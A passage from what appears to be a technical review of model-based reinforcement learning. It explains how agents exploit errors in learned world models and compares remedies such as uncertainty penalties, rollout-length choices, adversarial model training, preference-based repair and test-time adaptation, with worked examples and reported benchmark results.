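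Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the policy, with no new real experience. Dreamer's usual learning rule did not recover the skill in any of the three runs, while imitating the best quarter of the imagined rollouts recovered it in all three. Both methods used the same frozen model, so the model contained enough to relearn the task, and the failure came from how the agent learned from it. Nijjer suggests that overoptimistic value estimates may be one reason but did not test this.

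"Dream rehearsal" applies the same imitation during normal training, so the agent practises old tasks while learning new ones. It preserved all four tasks in all three runs, but performance on one of them, which involved a gap in a field of lava, kept fluctuating. After learning that task, the agent met the pass mark in only 27%, 19% and 42% of tests in the three runs.

There were three suspects:

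- **The rehearsal data.** This task had the largest collection of recordings and the most successful ones.
- **The model's physics.** The model separated endings from ordinary steps with a score of 0.95 to 1.0 from the earliest checkpoint on.
- **The scoring rule.** On this task, the rule that picked rollouts for imitation did little better than chance. It ranked a good rollout above a bad one 49% to 56% of the time.

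Episodes in the lava task lasted about 10 steps, but imagined rollouts ran for 15, and in 99.7% of them the episode ended before the last step. The rule still added rewards and a final value estimate after the episode ended, using latent states on which the model had never trained. As a result, the agent walked into the lava in 10% to 38% of the rollouts it imitated. The rule worked well on the longer tasks because they seldom ended within 15 steps.

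The first repair, weighting rewards by the chance that the episode was still running, made the ranking on longer tasks almost perfectly wrong. Rollouts that reached the goal ended and lost their final value estimate, while rollouts that merely wandered kept an optimistic one. Nijjer caught this by scoring imagined rollouts offline, before using the rule in a full training run. The final rule is

score = 10 (if realised reward > 0.3) + realised reward + γ^H · p_H · V(s_H)

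Realised reward is the discounted sum of predicted rewards, each multiplied by the probability that the episode has lasted that long. The last term is the value estimate after H steps, multiplied by the probability p_H of reaching that point. Suppose one rollout succeeds, earning 0.8 before it ends, while another earns nothing but has a discounted value estimate of 0.85. The second would rank higher without the bonus of 10, which puts the successful rollout first.

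With this rule, the lava task met the pass mark in 95%, 100% and 67% of tests. These results are better evidence for the diagnosis than the rule's perfect score in the offline check, because that check labelled rollouts by their imagined outcome, which is nearly what the rule ranks by. The evidence on the model's physics is also limited, because recognising an ending doesn't test whether the model predicts movement correctly. But changing the scoring rule removed most of the instability, so any remaining physics errors can't have been the main cause.

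## Trials of penalties, pessimism and rollout length

Many remedies for model exploitation restrict the agent by shortening its imagined rollouts, lowering its imagined rewards where the model is uncertain, or keeping it out of uncertain regions. When a restriction raises the real return, the researchers who proposed it tend to take this as evidence of the fault they meant to fix. That evidence is often weak, because anything that keeps an agent close to its data limits errors in the dynamics, rewards and values at once.

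### Short rollouts from recorded states

Before 2019, many methods started every imagined rollout at the beginning of the task. To practise the later parts, the agent needed rollouts as long as the task itself, and errors built up on the way. Researchers coped by testing on shortened versions of the benchmark tasks, as Janner and colleagues point out. Their method, MBPO, makes the length of a rollout independent of the length of the task:

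1. Train an ensemble of networks on all the real experience so far. Each network predicts a bell-shaped distribution over the next state and reward.
2. Take an action in the environment and store the result.
3. Draw many states at random from the stored experience. From each, run the current policy in the model for k steps, with a randomly chosen member of the ensemble making each prediction.
4. Update the policy and the value function several times on these imagined steps, then return to step 2. Retrain the ensemble at regular intervals.

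Some of the recorded states come from the end of a task, so the agent can practise that part without first simulating the steps before it. MBPO learned much faster than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free methods. Janner and colleagues concluded that combining an ensemble with short rollouts is enough to prevent model exploitation.

MBPO's success fits the view that compounding error had been the main problem, but MBPO also changed where rollouts start and kept collecting new data that could correct the model. The new data seem to have mattered a great deal, since Ni and colleagues report that MBPO does worse on fixed datasets than methods that penalize uncertainty.

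### A price on uncertainty

MOPO, which Yu and colleagues published in 2020, adapted MBPO to offline learning. It keeps the short rollouts and changes the reward:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ·U(s, a)

U(s, a) is an estimate of the model's uncertainty about the result of action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty for that uncertainty.

The formula comes with a guarantee if the penalty is large enough everywhere. Suppose the rewards are known, and λU is always at least the amount by which the model's wrong prediction can change the discounted value of the next state. Added up over a rollout, the penalties then cover the whole effect of the model's errors, so no policy's penalised return exceeds its real return. The penalised return also falls short of the real one by at most twice the policy's total penalty. The policy that does best in the penalised model therefore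 satisfies, for any rival policy,

real return of learned policy ≥ real return of rival − 2 × rival's total penalty

The right-hand side depends on the model's uncertainty in the states the rival policy visits, and no longer on which states the learned policy visits. Ross and Bagnell needed new data from the environment to remove that dependence on the learned policy, whereas a valid penalty removes it without new data.

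The safe and risky actions from the first section show how hard a valid penalty is to find. The safe action is worth 5, and the recordings contain 20 tries of the risky one, with one death. Suppose five models, trained on resampled versions of these recordings, put the risk of death at 0, 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10. The average is 0.05 and the standard deviation, which serves as U, is also 0.05. If a randomly chosen model makes each prediction, the penalised return of the risky action is

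(1 − 0.05λ)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95)

With λ = 2 the penalised return is 6.21, and the agent still takes the risky action. With λ = 8 it is 4.14, and the agent takes the safe action. The choice changes at λ = 5.5, and at about λ = 9.6 the penalised return equals the real return of 3.57. At that λ, if the safe action carries no penalty, the agent's return is at least 5 under the guarantee.

A developer with only offline data can't work out any of these thresholds, because they depend on the true risk of 0.2. The five models would disagree by just as much if the true risk were 0.05, but λ = 8 would then limit the agent to a return of 5 when it could earn 6.90.

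It is also unclear what a penalty measures. MOPO based its penalty on the randomness that the networks predict in an outcome. Chance of this kind can remain large however many data there are, as with a coin that someone has tossed a million times. Ni and colleagues relate such penalties to planning against an opponent who can make the dynamics worse at a price α. If the price is high, the value of an action is approximately

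average value of the next state − (variance of that value)/(2α)

The variance includes randomness in the environment as well as uncertainty about the dynamics. Penalizing it can therefore make an agent avoid risky actions in general, which may help with a robot that falls easily, even if the model predicts the falls correctly.

MOReL, also published in 2020 by Kidambi and colleagues, sends the imagined agent into a halt state with a large penalty and no exit when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.03 would rule out the risky action whatever its imagined rewards, while one of 0.06 would leave its full return of 6.90 unchanged.

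MOReL's halt state also replaces the value function's estimate in the uncertain region with a fixed bad outcome, while MOPO still uses the estimate. Ni and colleagues see this as the reason MOReL can use much longer rollouts than MOPO despite severe compounding errors. Because the halt state blocks both wrong predictions and wrong value estimates, we can't tell from MOReL's success which was the greater danger.

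### The case for long rollouts

A short rollout contains few wrong predictions, but it makes the agent rely on a value estimate for everything that follows. For a rollout of H steps, the target for the first action is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_H + γ^H × (value estimate at the end)

In offline learning, the value estimate at the end of a rollout tends to be too high, as with edge-of-reach states. A longer rollout shrinks the factor γ^H that weights this estimate and replaces part of the estimate with predicted rewards. Ni and colleagues argue that an agent without penalties needs long rollouts for this reason.

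The best length depends on how fast the model's errors grow. In an invented case with γ = 0.99, the value estimate is 50 too high. The model predicts the first reward correctly, and its error then grows by a fixed amount per step: 0.001 for a good model and 0.01 for a poor one. If all the errors point upwards, the target is too high by these amounts:

| Rollout length | Part due to the value estimate | Total, good model | Total, poor model |
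|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.5 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| 64 | 26.3 | 27.6 | 39.6 |
| 256 | 3.8 | 11.0 | 75.7 |
| 512 | 0.3 | 9.8 | 95.7 |

The longest of the four rollouts works best with the good model. With the poor model, 64 steps works best, and 512 steps is twice as bad as five. The best rollout length therefore depends on the model and the value function.

NEUBAY, the method of Ni and colleagues, is designed to make every rollout as long as its model allows. It trains an ensemble of 100 models and draws one for each rollout. The rollout ends when the ensemble's disagreement about an imagined step exceeds the highest disagreement found in the recorded data. The value function then estimates the remaining return, with no penalty. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

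For rollouts of this length, Ni and colleagues also had to add layer normalisation to the networks. It limits how far a predicted state can move in one step, so the distance from the starting state can grow at most linearly with the number of steps. Without it, predictions for a simulated cheetah exploded after about ten steps. Layer normalisation prevents this but does not guarantee that the predictions are accurate.

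They tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets and report new best average scores on seven, three of them by a statistically significant margin. On the recordings of a moderately good policy for Walker2d, for example, the score rose from the previous best of 95.5 to 106.4. Averaged over whole benchmarks, the best pessimistic methods with a world model still did better:

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
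|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, simulated walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL, simulated walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, a robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

Varying the cut-off gave the clearest support for the discounting argument. When Ni and colleagues lowered it from the highest ensemble disagreement on recorded steps to the 99th percentile, the average score on the D4RL walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 45.1. At the 90th percentile, it fell to 22.5. Lower cut-offs kept the agent on predictions that the ensemble agreed about more closely, so scores should have risen if wrong predictions had been the main danger. Instead, scores fell and the value estimates grew far too high.

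Long rollouts and pessimism can also work together. ADM-v2, a method from the same year by Ni and colleagues, runs its rollouts to the end of the episode and adds a penalty. In its tests, very long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong and could do harm when it was weak. Without a strong penalty, a method needs another way to end rollouts that have gone wrong, and NEUBAY uses its cut-off for this.

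### The arm that nobody pulled

Pessimism hurts performance when the best action is missing from the data. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a two-armed bandit, a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, or arms, with unknown chances of paying out. The recordings cover only one arm, which pays half the time. When an ensemble is trained on them, its models' predictions differ about ten times as much for the other arm as for the recorded one. With a large enough penalty, the agent pulls the recorded arm in all 100 rounds, even if the other would pay every time.

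NEUBAY trains the agent to do well on average over all the models in the ensemble. The unfamiliar arm is better in some models and worse in others, and the agent can't tell in advance which kind it will face. It therefore needs memory to try the unfamiliar arm for a while and then stay with whichever arm gives more reward.

Suppose the agent tries the unfamiliar arm ten times and keeps using it if it gives a point more than half the time. If that arm gives a point 90% of the time, the agent scores about 90 over the 100 rounds, 40 more than the pessimistic agent's 50. If it gives a point 10% of the time, the agent scores about 46, four fewer than the pessimistic agent.

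A wrong pull in this task loses the agent at most one payment. In the safe-or-risky example, a wrong choice can end the run, and on a real robot it can break something. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring penalties where safety matters.

The bandit also explains only part of NEUBAY's results. Ni and colleagues trained a version without memory, so it couldn't adapt during an episode. It averaged 75.8 on D4RL's walking and running tasks, compared with 80.1 for the full agent, and did slightly better than the full agent on NeoRL, with 66.8 against 64.7. Adapting to an unknown environment therefore can't be the main reason for the good scores on those tasks. But on the four AntMaze datasets where NEUBAY had any success, removing memory cut the average from 43.2 to 1.3.

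NEUBAY also does not have an advantage with every kind of gap in the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies and on 5 of 7 from middling policies with moderately varied behaviour, but on only 3 of 15 from middling policies with a narrow range of behaviour. The bandit example favoured this approach despite having the narrowest possible recordings, because the ensemble had to guess only one unknown number and its guesses ranged widely enough to include the truth. A hundred networks with the same design, trained on the same narrow recordings of a robot, may all be wrong in the same way, and the agent then prepares for the wrong possibilities. Ni and colleagues likewise suspect that their ensemble represents the possibilities poorly in such cases.

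### Several actions per prediction

A rollout can cover many steps with few predictions if each prediction spans several actions. In MAC, a method from Park and colleagues, the model takes the current state and a chunk of ten actions, and predicts the state after the tenth action and the total discounted reward along the way. Ten predictions then cover 100 steps, so the value estimate at the end has a weight of only γ¹⁰⁰, and the model takes its own output as input nine times instead of 99.

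Most possible ten-action sequences never occur in the recordings, so MAC also restricts which ones the agent can choose. It trains a generative network to imitate the recorded sequences, samples candidates from it, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Because these candidates resemble recorded behaviour, MAC needs no penalty for uncertainty.

Park and colleagues trained MAC on up to 100 million recorded steps. It succeeded 30% of the time in a task with eight cubes and 99% in a large button puzzle. None of the earlier world-model methods they tested exceeded 1% on either. MAC never succeeded in a giant maze for a simulated humanoid, while a method without a world model reached 82%. Park and colleagues attribute MAC's failure there to the sudden changes in motion when feet hit the ground, which are hard to predict in chunks of any length.

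They also compared chunks of 1, 5, 10 and 25 actions. Over a recorded sequence of 100 steps in the puzzle task, the one-action model's errors grew without limit, and longer chunks reduced them substantially. The agent couldn't solve the eight-cube task at all without chunks. Very long chunks lowered success again, because the result of many consecutive actions is hard to predict all at once.

Restricting the actions was just as important. On five shorter tasks, MAC averaged 67%. When Park and colleagues replaced the generative network with a simpler one that outputs a single bell-shaped distribution, the average fell to almost zero. When they kept the generative network but trained a policy to raise the estimated value directly, instead of choosing among imitated candidate actions, the average was 28%.

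These drops may have different causes. If some recordings show an arm passing an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a bell-shaped distribution fitted to them centres on the path through the middle, so the simpler network probably failed at imitation. Training a policy to raise the value directly gives it more freedom to leave the recorded behaviour, so exploitation is a better fit for the drop to 28%. That drop still doesn't show whether the policy exploited the model or the value function.

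### When to stop trusting a rollout

Other recent methods try to detect when a particular rollout has gone too far. Hao and colleagues trained a second network to estimate how common a situation is in the training data, and lowered the reward in situations with low estimates. With this penalty, the score on Cheetah-Run no longer declined late in training, and the score excluding the penalty rose above its earlier maximum.

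Hao and colleagues call this an initial indication, and it rests on a single training curve. It supports the view that policy shift is part of the cause, since the penalty depends only on how unfamiliar a situation is. But the value function has also had the least training in unfamiliar situations, and the experiment did not separate this effect from policy shift.

Gupta and Lee use density to decide how much of a rollout should count, without changing the rewards. They add two small networks to Dreamer that estimate whether each imagined step leads towards sparser or denser regions of the recorded latent states. The method sums these estimates along the rollout. Once the total falls below a threshold, the training target replaces the remaining imagined rewards with the value estimate at that point. A softer version gradually reduces the weight of those rewards instead. Every total starts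 at zero, so a rollout that begins in a sparse region initially looks as safe as one that begins in a dense region.

The table gives average returns late in training, over ten runs per method:

| Task | Dreamer | Sharp cut-off | Gradual cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 653 | 790 | 816 |
| Finger Turn Hard | 823 | 924 | 825 |
| Walker Run | 667 | 744 | 723 |
| Walker Walk | 946 | 944 | 951 |
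| Pong | 20.8 | 20.5 | 20.8 |

On Walker Walk the agents with a cut-off learned faster but ended level with Dreamer, and on Pong they gained nothing by the end.

Most of the improvement on Cheetah Run seems to come from the extra networks rather than from shortening rollouts. In one control, Gupta and Lee left out part of the density estimate. The total then never reached the threshold, so the agent trained the extra networks but kept all 14 imagined steps. It averaged 798 over the last fifth of training, while the agent with a working cut-off kept about six steps and averaged 832. Plain Dreamer scored 653, though that figure was measured slightly differently. Gupta and Lee don't know why the extra networks help. The networks can't improve the world model directly, but they share its optimiser, which may change how it trains.

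Cutting rollouts to six steps helped here, whereas early cut-offs ruined NEUBAY's performance. This is probably because Dreamer keeps collecting experience that can correct its value estimates, so relying on them sooner does less harm. The change in reliance is also small. At Dreamer's discount of 0.997, a value estimate has a weight of 96% when it is 14 steps away and 98% when it is six steps away.

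Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, use ensemble disagreement to discard whole rollouts. They add five small networks to Dreamer and record how much the networks usually disagree at each step of a rollout. They flag a state as suspicious if its disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the average for that step, and discard a rollout if at least a quarter of its states are flagged. Separate averages for each step worked better than one for the whole rollout, because disagreement normally rises as a rollout gets longer.

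The same agent also receives a bonus for reaching states where the networks disagree, whereas MOPO subtracts uncertainty from the reward. The bonus makes sense for an online agent because it can visit those states and observe what happens.

On a simulated motorway, the agent drove 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for Dreamer, and earned a reward of 476, compared with 375. Its crash score was worse, at 3,064 against 2,449, though the longer distance may account for that. On six control tasks it averaged 608, against 457 for Dreamer, and it beat all its rivals on four of five Atari games. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose control tasks and games on which Dreamer had done poorly, so the average gain on other tasks and games may be smaller.

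In the driving task, the bonus and the filter each improved on Dreamer when used alone, and using both worked best. The bonus probably works by improving the data, since the agent visited a wider range of states. The filter's success suggests that some rollouts were harmful, but Liu and colleagues did not check whether the discarded rollouts had larger errors than the rest. Berger and colleagues found that disagreement in Dreamer's type of model can stay low while the error grows, in which case the filter would keep inaccurate rollouts.

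### Why a penalty might work

Sims and colleagues showed that penalised methods can collapse when the true dynamics replace the learned model, so their penalties had been preventing something besides model error. NEUBAY can run with or without a penalty, which gives another test of what penalties do. Its average score on the D4RL walking and running tasks was 80.1 with no penalty, 79.8 and 80.4 with two mild ones, and 57.4 with the strongest. A penalty that mainly kept the agent away from wrong predictions should help most in rollouts of hundreds of steps, where errors have the most time to build up. Even the best penalty raised the average by only 0.3, which suggests that penalties in short-rollout methods had largely been keeping value estimates low, as long rollouts already do.

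Penalties had large effects on some datasets, however, which the average does not show. On one Hopper dataset, a penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8, which means that long rollouts and the cut-off had left a serious problem unsolved there. On AntMaze, every penalty Ni and colleagues tried made the agent much worse. They suggest that sparse rewards already make exploration difficult in these mazes.

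Very different measures of uncertainty also lead to similar results. In the comparison by Ni and colleagues, MOBILE, which checks whether the models agree about values, averaged 80.0 on the D4RL walking and running tasks. SUMO, which looks for the nearest neighbours of an imagined step, averaged 81.5, and MoMo, which uses a learned energy function, averaged 80.9. All three measures plausibly rise as the agent leaves its data, and a rough measure of that distance may be enough. If success depended on locating the model's errors precisely, the scores would probably differ more. Even rewarding uncertainty can occasionally help. Ni and colleagues cite a version of MOPO that did this and performed well on recordings of random running, though worse on the other datasets.

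The benchmark scores also depend on information that an offline developer doesn't have. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by running the finished policies in the true environment, as is common for such benchmarks. The datasets that gained most from a penalty each needed a different λ. The scores therefore show that a suitable amount of restraint exists for many tasks, but choosing it from the recordings alone remains an open problem. MAC depends less on this tuning, since Park and colleagues used the same chunk length and rollout length for every task.

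## Trials of correcting the model

A penalty or a short rollout keeps the agent away from a wrong prediction, but the prediction stays wrong. Other remedies change the model itself. They differ mainly in where the correction comes from:

| Remedy | Source of the correction | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying the policy and retraining the model | Real outcomes of the policy's actions | Repeated access to the environment |
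| Training the model on its own predictions | Real outcomes of the same actions | An environment that can run alongside the model and restart, usually a simulator |
| Training the model against the policy | The assumption that unrecorded outcomes are bad | Only the recorded data |
| Learning from preferences | Judgements of which transition looks more realistic | People to make the judgements |
| Adapting the model during the task | Real outcomes of the last few actions | Access to the environment while the agent is in use |

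### Deploying, recording and retraining

The simplest correction is to keep repeating the training loop from the first section, so that the model learns from each new policy's real runs. This removes exploits because a policy that exploits a model error also collects the real data that corrects it. In the safe-or-risky example, the agent always takes the overrated risky action, so about three real runs produce enough deaths to switch it back to the safe one.

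With ten equally bad risky actions and 20 tries of each, an average of about two look better than the safe action, and the loop has to correct these overestimates one at a time. Ross and Bagnell's theorem relies on the same mechanism. This mechanism corrects only overrated actions, because the agent collects no data on actions it avoids.

Robot researchers use this loop too. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) took policies that had exploited their model and ran them on a real humanoid in seven rounds of data collection. *VLAW* (2026) and *Rollback* (2026) also retrain their models on the policy's real attempts.

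### Learning from another agent's data

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested what an agent loses without this loop. They trained three kinds of DreamerV3 agent:

- The active agent collected its own experience for a million steps, as Dreamer normally does.
- The passive agent had all of the active agent's recordings from the start and added nothing to them.
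- The tandem agent learned from the same recordings in exactly the order in which the active agent had used them. Only its initial network weights were different.

In a small maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The places along its path appeared in the recordings a median of 650 times, compared with 55 for the passive agent's path and 37 for the tandem agent's. Both offline agents had wandered into parts of the maze for which their models had little training data. At one point the passive agent's model predicted that the agent was near the goal when it was still far away.

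The full study covered 31 tasks: nine simulated control tasks, each in two versions (one with physical states and one with images), eight robot-arm tasks and five simplified Atari games. Chen and colleagues plot the shortfalls but don't list the numbers. Offline agents, especially the tandem agents, commonly scored lower than active ones. Passive agents sometimes learned faster at first, because they had good recordings from the beginning, but then became erratic or got worse. In a few games, such as Space Invaders, they had no shortfall.

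The researchers' explanation is that only the active agent can correct the errors its own policy exploits. Training on another agent's recordings doesn't help enough because it corrects the errors that the other agent's policy exploits.

To test this, Chen and colleagues copied the active agent's world model into the tandem agent at every training step, so that only the policy and the value function differed. The shortfall almost vanished on a one-legged hopping task but stayed large on a four-legged robot. This fits the explanation, but a faulty value function could also produce the same result. In 2021, Ostrovski and colleagues had found a similar shortfall in agents with no world model.

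Letting the passive agent add some experience of its own largely solved the problem. When its own data amounted to 10% of the original recordings, it generally matched the active agent. An adaptive version added data only when the model's error on the agent's latest episodes was more than 1.35 times its error on the recordings. This version did about as well while adding an average of 5.67%, ranging from nothing on two tasks to 20% on a reaching task with images.

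The 5.67% figure leaves out the real steps used to decide when to add data. The agent ran four real test episodes at each of 200 checks. In tasks with 500-step episodes, that makes 400,000 steps, about seven times the average amount of added data. Less frequent checks would use fewer steps, but the method as tested reduces training data more than it reduces real interaction.

Broader recordings also helped. Chen and colleagues had an active agent collect data by seeking out states where an ensemble disagreed. Passive agents trained on these data did much better in many tasks, but on hard tasks most of the recordings were irrelevant and scores stayed low. Rewarding both exploration and progress worked better on those tasks. Recordings from the second half of the active agent's training gave worse results than a mixture from both halves. By the second half the agent was mostly succeeding, so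 its recordings contained few of the mistakes that a learner will make.

### Training a model on its own predictions

A model learns from new recordings what follows a real state, but in a rollout its input is mostly its own predictions. Talvitie (2016) studied a way to train a model for such inputs in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The model and the environment start from the same state and are given the same actions. At each step, the model receives its own previous prediction, even if it is wrong, and learns to predict the state the environment reaches next.

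The paper's example is a game in which a spaceship shoots at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves back and forth. The model receives only the current image, so when a bullseye is in the middle, the model cannot predict which way the bullseye will move. It can predict everything else perfectly. Even so, the model with the lowest possible one-step error was nearly useless for planning. One misplaced bullseye produced an image that would never appear in the game. The model had never trained on such images, so the targets dissolved within a few steps. A model trained on its own predictions still misplaces the bullseye, but it keeps the targets intact.

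Talvitie proved that this kind of error is a better guide to planning than ordinary one-step error. The result holds for environments without randomness and for rollout policies that choose actions without looking at the state:

average value error ≤ 2M · Σ γᵗ · (average chance that the model misses the true next state at step t, given its own prediction as input)

M is the largest reward, and the sum runs over the steps of the rollout. The bound is never looser than the corresponding one for errors on real inputs, because it accounts for the model's recovery from earlier errors. In the shooting game with moving bullseyes, the method learned a good policy while standard training failed. Standard training did better when the bullseyes stood still, which made a perfect model possible.

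The method fails when the environment is random. Suppose a coin lands heads or tails and then lies still. A perfect model samples its own outcome, which differs from the real one half the time. The training data then pair a sampled tails with a real heads, so the model learns that a coin lying on the table can turn over.

A later method no longer requires running the planner alongside the environment. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) slightly alters recorded latent states and actions in the direction that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the results, which stand in for the unfamiliar states a planner would reach. This training also made the planner's objective smoother, which helps planners that use gradients to improve their actions.

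### Training the model against the policy

An offline developer can't find out what really happens in an unfamiliar state, but can make the model assume the worst. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, alternate between improving the policy in the model and changing the model to make the policy do worse. The model minimises

λ × imagined return − average log-probability of the recorded transitions

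The second term keeps the model's predictions close to the data. Where there are no data, only the first term matters, so the model predicts bad outcomes for any action the policy takes there.

In the safe-or-risky example, raising the modelled risk from 0.05 to one in nine lowers the risky return from 6.90 to 5 and the average log-probability of the 20 recorded tries by only about 0.02. With λ above roughly 0.03, the modelled risk rises past one in nine and the agent chooses the safe action. As with a penalty, the agent would do this even if the risky action were better. The method removes the incentive to exploit an error but doesn't make the model more accurate.

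On 12 datasets of simulated walking and running, agents averaged 68.9 with the adversarial term and 57.9 without it, on the scale where an expert scores 100. On some datasets, agents did best without the term. The method averaged only 11 on six AntMaze datasets, where the best method without a world model averaged 63. Rigter and colleagues chose the settings for each dataset by testing in the true environment, but agents still averaged 65.5 on the walking and running tasks when the settings were chosen by how stable the value estimates were. Their rollouts lasted only two or five steps, so the adversarial term, like a penalty, may have helped partly by keeping value estimates low.

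*PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz et al., 2026), a recent successor, trains a policy to play Minecraft in ways that a video world model predicts badly. The policy's reward is the difference between what the model predicts and what the game shows. The world model then trains on the real outcomes of these episodes, mixed half and half with human play. Episodes lose priority as the model gets better at predicting them.

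The opponent can find exploits of its own. With only a weak penalty for departing from its original style of play, it learned to swing the camera wildly, which causes large prediction errors but gives the model little useful training data. When the penalty was stronger, the world model did better on all four evaluations than one given the same amount of extra training on the original policy's play. Güzel and colleagues tested the model's predictions, though, and an opponent that looks for large errors won't necessarily find the ones that an agent with a task could exploit for reward.

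### Asking which transition looks real

*RENEW* uses judgements instead of real outcomes. A judge sees two imagined transitions and picks the more realistic one. The judge has to assess realism rather than success, because a judge who wants the agent to reach the goal might prefer a run in which the agent passes through a wall.

The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for learning from comparisons, which developers often use to train reward predictors. Here the world model's own probabilities take the place of the reward. For single transitions, which the experiments used, the formula is

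predicted chance that the judge picks A = p(A)/(p(A) + p(B))

where p is the probability that the world model gives to each transition. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the chance assigned to the judge's actual choice. Suppose the model gives probability 0.6 to walking through a wall and 0.2 to stopping at it. The predicted chance of the judge picking the stop is 0.25, and the loss is 1.39. If training reverses the two probabilities, the loss falls to 0.29.

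One comparison carries little information. Learning simple puzzles from nothing took about a million comparisons to do as well as, or better than, training on 1,000 recorded transitions. *RENEW* therefore starts from a trained model and asks mostly about states where an ensemble disagrees. With 1,600 comparisons, it repaired models of mazes better than the same method with evenly spread questions. The table gives the percentage of transitions that each model predicted correctly:

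| Maze size | Before repair | Evenly spread questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

On two continuous control tasks, evenly spread questions did better when each question offered two candidates, probably because ensemble disagreement predicted error less well on those tasks.

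In these experiments, a program rather than a person labeled each transition by comparing it with the true next state, so the labels had no mistakes and could reflect differences too small for people to see. The method is also better at correcting impossible events than wrong probabilities. In the safe-or-risky example, surviving and dying both look realistic, so a judge comparing one of each could not tell that the model gives dying a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.2.

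### Adapting the model during the task

A model can also go wrong after training because the environment changes, for example when the camera image becomes darker. Test-time adaptation keeps updating the model while the agent works. An earlier method, AdaJEPA, plans a few actions, carries out the first part of the plan, takes one training step on the last five observed transitions, and plans again. After each task it restores the original model.

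Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, argue that prediction error is an incomplete goal for these updates. The model learns only about the actions the agent takes, so it can predict those perfectly and still be wrong about the ones that would reach the goal. An agent that overestimates the risk in the safe-or-risky example plays safe, so its predictions always come true. Their method, OpTTA, therefore minimises

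prediction error + α × predicted distance from the goal under the planner's candidate plans

The added term makes the model optimistic about the plans under consideration. The term's weight starts at zero and grows with each replanning step. If an optimistic plan fails, the prediction term corrects the model using the result.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within 30 replanning steps, averaged over seven kinds of image corruption. "Temporal straightening" is another latent world model. The updates changed only the part of each model that predicts the next latent state.

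| World model and task | No adaptation | Prediction only | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | 58.5 | 62.4 | 68.5 |
| LeWorldModel, reaching | 52.8 | 60.3 | 70.8 |
| LeWorldModel, two rooms | 61.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 |
| Temporal straightening, Push-T | 47.8 | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | 45.3 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

OpTTA raised the success rate by an average of 13.5 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for prediction-only adaptation, across settings that included three with changed colours, shapes or physics. Both methods made navigation between two rooms slightly worse, and Mete and colleagues don't know why.

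On Push-T, OpTTA helped about as much with clean images as with corrupted ones, so much of its benefit doesn't depend on a changed environment. With clean images, it raised success from 80% to 92% for LeWorldModel and from 68% to 92% for temporal straightening. The comparison with AdaJEPA depends on which layers adapt. In one Push-T test with darkened images, updating the first block of the prediction network instead of the last raised AdaJEPA's success from 45% to 69%, while OpTTA's stayed between 73% and 76%.

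OpTTA and RAMBO add almost the same term to the model's loss but with opposite signs, which makes OpTTA's model optimistic and RAMBO's pessimistic. When Mete and colleagues reversed the sign in OpTTA, it succeeded less often than prediction-only adaptation in both tasks they tried. Optimism suits an agent that can replan after a plan fails, as the agent can in all of these tasks.

### Corrections that cause new errors

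In the safe-or-risky example, each action has its own count of deaths, so correcting one count doesn't change the others. But a neural network uses the same weights for many predictions, so a correction to one prediction can make others worse.

Talvitie saw performance crash when one model was used for every step of the rollout, even though a perfect model was attainable. To correct a badly garbled image, the model had to learn, for example, that targets can appear out of nowhere. It then produced worse images in the next round, which required worse corrections. Using a separate model for each step prevented the crash. Keeping the training rollouts short also prevented it, but is not guaranteed to do so.

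Preferences can overwrite correct predictions too. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 100,000 comparisons spread evenly over the states raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043. *RENEW* lowered the error to 0.026 with the same number of comparisons, perhaps because it mostly left alone the states that the model already predicted well.

Adding too little new data can also be worse than adding none. When the passive agents in the study by Chen and colleagues added only 1% of their own experience, their scores varied widely on several tasks and sometimes fell below those of agents that had added nothing. The researchers suggest that the model overfitted the old recordings between additions, and that the few new episodes acted as noise.

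None of these cases shows a policy finding a new exploit in a repaired model. To look for one, an experimenter would have to train a fresh policy after each repair and test it in the environment. *RENEW* measured prediction error and uncertainty but trained no policy in the repaired models. The seven rounds on the humanoid robot could mean that each repair exposed another weakness, or that a single round did not fully remove the first one.

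## Robots trained and tested in video world models

A robot can practise only as fast as it moves, and someone has to reset the scene after each attempt. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues that these constraints limit robots more than the learning algorithm does, and that robots should do most of their practice in a world model. Many of these models generate video because robot policies now commonly work from camera images.

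### From a real image to an imagined reward

The policies are mostly vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They first learn by imitating human demonstrations. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR+*, then improved one such policy on six tasks, including folding a towel and stacking cups:

1. They ran the policy on the real robot 120 times per task and recorded its successes and failures.
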